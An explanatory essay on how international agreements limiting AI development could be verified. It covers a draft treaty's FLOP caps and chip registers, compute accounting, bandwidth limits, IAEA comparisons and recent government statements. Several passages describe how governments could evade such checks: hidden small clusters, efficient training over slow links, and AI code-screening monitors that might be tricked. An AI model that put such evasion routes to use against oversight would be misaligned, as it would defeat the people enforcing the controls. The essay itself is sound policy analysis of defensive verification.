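To find out what a data centre is computing, a foreign government needs people or instruments inside it. Researchers have designed several ways to do this, but almost none have been put into practice. One of the most detailed plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. It would stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

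### What the draft treaty would limit

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek could not have trained DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, so a treaty could only limit how much people improve them.

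| Rule | Main way of checking | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors and instruments at every declared site | Training at undeclared sites |
| Approval for 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors review code and data on site | Inspectors see commercial secrets |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites | Registers of serial numbers, sales records, police searches | Small clusters are hard to find |
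| New chips go only to monitored sites | Monitoring of memory makers, chip factories and assembly plants | Smuggling, and factories outside the treaty |
| No research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers | Some research needs few people and few chips |

Suppose a company wants to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP. It first gives the treaty's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing at the site, and they may not take any data away. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

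The procedure for chips resembles nuclear accounting. Each country has 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them into declared sites, and it updates its register every 90 days. Owners give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have watched its destruction. Big data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move its chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

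The draft limits clusters to 16 H100s because a cluster that size would reach the training limits slowly. At 50% use and with 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who hid 64 of these chips together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

Small clusters are also the hardest to find. According to the draft, intelligence agencies should find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily, may or may not find those with 1,000, and would have serious difficulty below 100. So foreign agencies could find the large sites without help, but enforcing the rule for small ones depends on each country's own police, who are of little use if their government is cheating.

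The draft treaty focuses on the training of new models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing ones could do much to advance AI research. METR has since estimated that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If a treaty took effect now, inspectors would also have to check what people were using existing models for, which the draft describes as much harder.

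### Who could order an inspection or a penalty

A member that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection. If every member of the treaty's Executive Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, though it need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Council also needs consensus for other decisions, so either country could presumably block a ruling that its own project broke the treaty.

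The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting them run their own intelligence operations. A member with credible evidence of a violation may also act without the Council, normally starting with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

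That promise might hold if the target were a small country. But it is hard to believe that China would accept an American strike on one of its data centres, or that the United States would accept a Chinese strike on one of its own, just because both had signed a clause years earlier. Force can also end inspections, as it did in Iran.

A country that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and then give up or disable its larger clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. *An International Agreement* mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but leaves them out of the treaty text.

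### Checking a ban on research

Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, examined the research ban separately in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The paper leaves open which research to ban and lists 28 ways to check whether people comply.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, international search warrants, sting operations |
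| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review by AI |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research from being built or copied |

Whistleblower programmes are among the simplest. The American securities regulator pays people who report fraud 10–30% of the money it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret. If each member of a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an

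1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

chance of exposure within the year. With five people the chance is about 5%. A government would also choose its staff for loyalty, which lowers both figures.

Resident auditors would work full time inside companies that have the skills to break the ban. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor can't read all the code a large AI company produces, so Scher would have an AI screen it and alert a person only when something looked like forbidden research, which would also reveal less of the company's other work. But foreign inspectors would need proof that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it, and there is no established way to provide that.

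Inspectors could also check large training runs for methods that were unknown before the ban. Suppose a secret team finds a better design using eight chips in a basement. The team would need thousands of chips to benefit much from it, and most clusters of that size would be under inspection. If inspectors found the unfamiliar design in a proposed training run, they would have evidence of forbidden research without having found the basement.

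To keep AI systems from doing the forbidden research, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research skill. Scher's paper acknowledges that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The rule would also come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Why undeclared data centres are the main difficulty

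Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because a hidden team could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. Barnett found that eight H100s are enough for much of this research, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. The only conspicuous parts of a data centre are its chips and the building that holds them, and a small team doesn't need many chips or a large building.

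AI that can do research would make secret projects harder to detect. A secret project now needs skilled people, who may talk, and governments could interview many of the relevant researchers and track where they work. Once AI can replace these researchers, a project might need only chips and a handful of trusted staff, so interviews and whistleblowers would expose less. However, inspectors could watch AI systems at declared sites far more closely than would be acceptable with people.

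A ban could still cut research effort to 1–10%, by Scher's guess. But checks work best on organisations willing to declare themselves, and a hostile government's secret laboratory would not do so.

### Repression and lost research

A government could use the same powers to silence critics or spy on universities. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research, and says even well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly. The draft treaty acknowledges that tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments, but argues that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. The surveillance would begin at once, but this argument for it depends on how likely superintelligence is without a treaty.

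Mass screening would mostly flag innocent people. If 20 of 20,000 researchers were breaking the ban, a lie detector or software monitor that flags 80% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent would flag 16 violators and 999 innocent people. A democratic government might follow up with careful interviews. But China already restricts foreign travel by some AI staff, and a treaty would give it an internationally approved reason to restrict them further.

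The boundary of the ban would also be hard to draw. The draft encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, and forbids methods that make general-purpose models much cheaper to train. A chemist who finds a more efficient way to train a model of proteins may not know whether it also works for language. Under the draft, the technical body would decide, and could revise its decision as the field developed. Researchers would probably avoid some permitted work close to the boundary.

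Members would have to ban teaching and publishing the forbidden methods as well as using them. In the United States, such a ban would raise the constitutional question that Bernstein's encryption case left open. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on that law.

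### Instruments for large data centres

Other designs cover only big projects, so they don't depend on finding small ones hidden in basements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle provide evidence without the others.

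| Layer | What it would do | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip has done | Designs that rival countries can trust, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Suitable devices and software to analyse the data |
| Physical sensors | Measure power use and similar signals to check how much computing took place | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure computers to rerun samples |
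| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Little new technology |
| Interviews | Find inconsistencies in what staff say | Little new technology |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and false declarations | Agencies already do similar work |

The layers that involve people are nearly ready, but it is unclear how well they would work. The technical layers could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers have made substantial progress. For example, a government might not trust a security chip that a rival's company designed, because it could contain a hidden way in.

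Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how "compute accounting" would work. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This is close to the nuclear inspectors' calculation of material unaccounted for, and it has the same weakness at large sites. Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s, each of which performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour at 40% of peak speed. If inspectors can account for 95% of the 720 hours in a month, the rest amounts to

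0.05 × 10,000 × 720 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

In two months, the unexplained computing would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site the size of Colossus 2, that is less than a thousandth of a month's computing, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the site's computing each month. Unexplained time scattered over many chips would be awkward to use for a single training run, but inspectors would still need another way to rule out such a run.

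One option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that only answer questions send out a little text, so users would still get their answers in seconds. But chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, which are much larger. If a model has 100 billion weights and each update is 200 gigabytes, one exchange over a link that carries one gigabit a second takes 27 minutes, and 50,000 exchanges take two and a half years.

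Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones outside. They consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months, so the draft treaty would need smaller groups or further checks. Better methods of training over slow links could also undermine the limit. If they cut the data in each exchange a hundredfold, the two and a half years would shrink to nine days.

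Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make more pessimistic assumptions than Baker's team. They assume that developers can train efficiently across many small sites, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty must also cover. They think that under these conditions governments couldn't check compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armies won't let rivals inspect them.

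Their plan requires simple monitoring devices in every data centre and one special data centre that both sides have checked down to the hardware. That site would examine samples of each country's work and report only whether the country complied. The plan from Baker and colleagues also needs secure computers that both sides trust. Neither team has built such a site. The two teams' broad agreement is weak confirmation because Miles Brundage contributed to both papers and several other researchers in this small field work together.

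### What carries over from nuclear inspections and other treaties

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI and discussed three in detail. The one rated most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version searches the web twice a day for news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear work. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts spend up to an hour a day correcting the labels. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and shipping records, and independent researchers could set it up without any government's consent.

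Voluntary reporting ranks next, with medium feasibility. Some governments tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about their trade in uranium ore. AI companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, and Krawec proposes adding reports of misuse and outside audits. The third tool, the hardware inventory, is the least feasible. The tools that are easiest to copy are also the easiest to evade, because a secret project wouldn't publish its results or volunteer a report.

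The IAEA's measuring instruments don't carry over to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the people who run the plant, but that nobody can measure an AI's abilities in the same way. This is a serious objection to any treaty that limits what models can do. It is a weaker objection to limits on chips or FLOP, which is one reason the draft treaty uses those limits, though FLOP are only a rough guide to danger.

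The IAEA is only one model for checking an AI agreement. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database that covers 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties supplied the inspectors themselves 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors 47% of the time and relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as two-country treaties did.

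The draft treaty combines the two arrangements, with a technical body for all members and separate American and Chinese inspectors. It also bars members from interfering with one another's satellites and other spying equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in two-country treaties. However, the draft cites similar wording in the 1996 nuclear test ban, which is open to all countries, so their data may have missed a case. Their counts also record what negotiators chose, not which inspections caught cheats, and the work came out of a two-day research event.

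*Who watches the watchers what arms control history tells us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that treaties with many members gave them more opportunities to consult but less power to inspect. A plausible reason is that every additional government has its own secrets to protect. An AI agreement between the United States and China might therefore allow closer inspection than a global one, but it would leave out other countries with large numbers of chips.

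Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see a problem with pay. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would find it hard to hire people who understand the newest training methods, and harder to keep them.

### The lack of field trials

No government is publicly known to have let a rival's inspectors check how a data centre uses its AI chips. The tests so far are much narrower. Tee and Happel's experiments and Nvidia's location software deal with the identity and location of chips, but not with what they compute. Daley cites work measuring how much secret information leaked during six limited checking tasks, and notes that it doesn't show how a whole inspection system would perform against a government. AI companies already filter for forbidden requests to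 their models. Scher thinks the companies could easily add AI research to the forbidden list, but would find it hard to prove to foreigners that the filters covered everything.

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to defeat the equipment before anyone relies on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes trial audits of data centres the fifth and last phase in setting up an international AI agency. An international group of scientists set a precedent for starting sooner when it spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, work that governments later used in the 1996 test ban. Daley wants similar joint tests for AI, but in much shorter rounds.

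### What governments have said

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands.

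The third guardrail comes closest to inspection, but it involves experts checking companies, not governments checking one another. The list contains no limit on training, no register of chips and no penalty. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the UK's AI Security Institute will propose technical standards, which could add detail, before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain hopes for an agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit before it acts.

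The American position has been less consistent. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The same month, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US and China would hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". In its own account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said that AI should always remain under human control.

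The most specific promise came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The agreement Bessent described covers how armies use AI and wouldn't limit training. Public accounts of the talks mention no limit on FLOP or right to inspect. A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful, because it would give each side practice in disclosing embarrassing information to the other.

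The American government also has little capacity to carry out inspections yet. The Associated Press puts the budget of its AI standards centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of what the British institute receives.

### Whether access would be enough

Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about what governments could check, even at short notice. They argue that inspectors with enough access can often do without technology that isn't ready. Inspectors don't need a chip that securely reports its location if they can walk into the building, count the chips and install cameras. They could also recognise forbidden training more reliably if the operator let them see some of its code. On this view, governments could start checking large data centres soon and replace inspectors with instruments later.

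This optimism assumes that governments badly want an agreement. Daley doubts that they would grant such access, because it could be used for spying. When one government hands over less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more. Opponents of the treaty in both countries can always point to some form of cheating that inspectors might miss. Daley suggests designing the equipment so that the inspected country can see exactly what data the equipment has collected and passed on.

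Rival governments have accepted each other's inspectors for long periods. Under a 1987 missile treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. But these inspectors could not go inside the factories; they watched the gates, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left. To learn what a data centre is training, an inspector would have to get much closer to its secrets, or use instruments that nobody has yet shown to work against a government determined to cheat.

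Even if inspectors get in, other governments may do nothing about what they find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an AI agency would depend on its members for enforcement, as the IAEA does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that countries tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger one automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Inspectors also need to discover a forbidden training run before anyone copies the finished model, because punishing the developer won't recover the copies.

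Belfield proposes rewarding compliance by letting only countries that meet an international agency's standards import the most advanced chips. This would give buyers something like the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency couldn't withhold the chips itself. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, export controls belong to governments, so the countries that make the chips would have to act together. Losing access to new chips would be a heavy penalty for most countries, but a much lighter one for China, which makes some of its own, and it would hardly affect the United States, whose companies design most of them.
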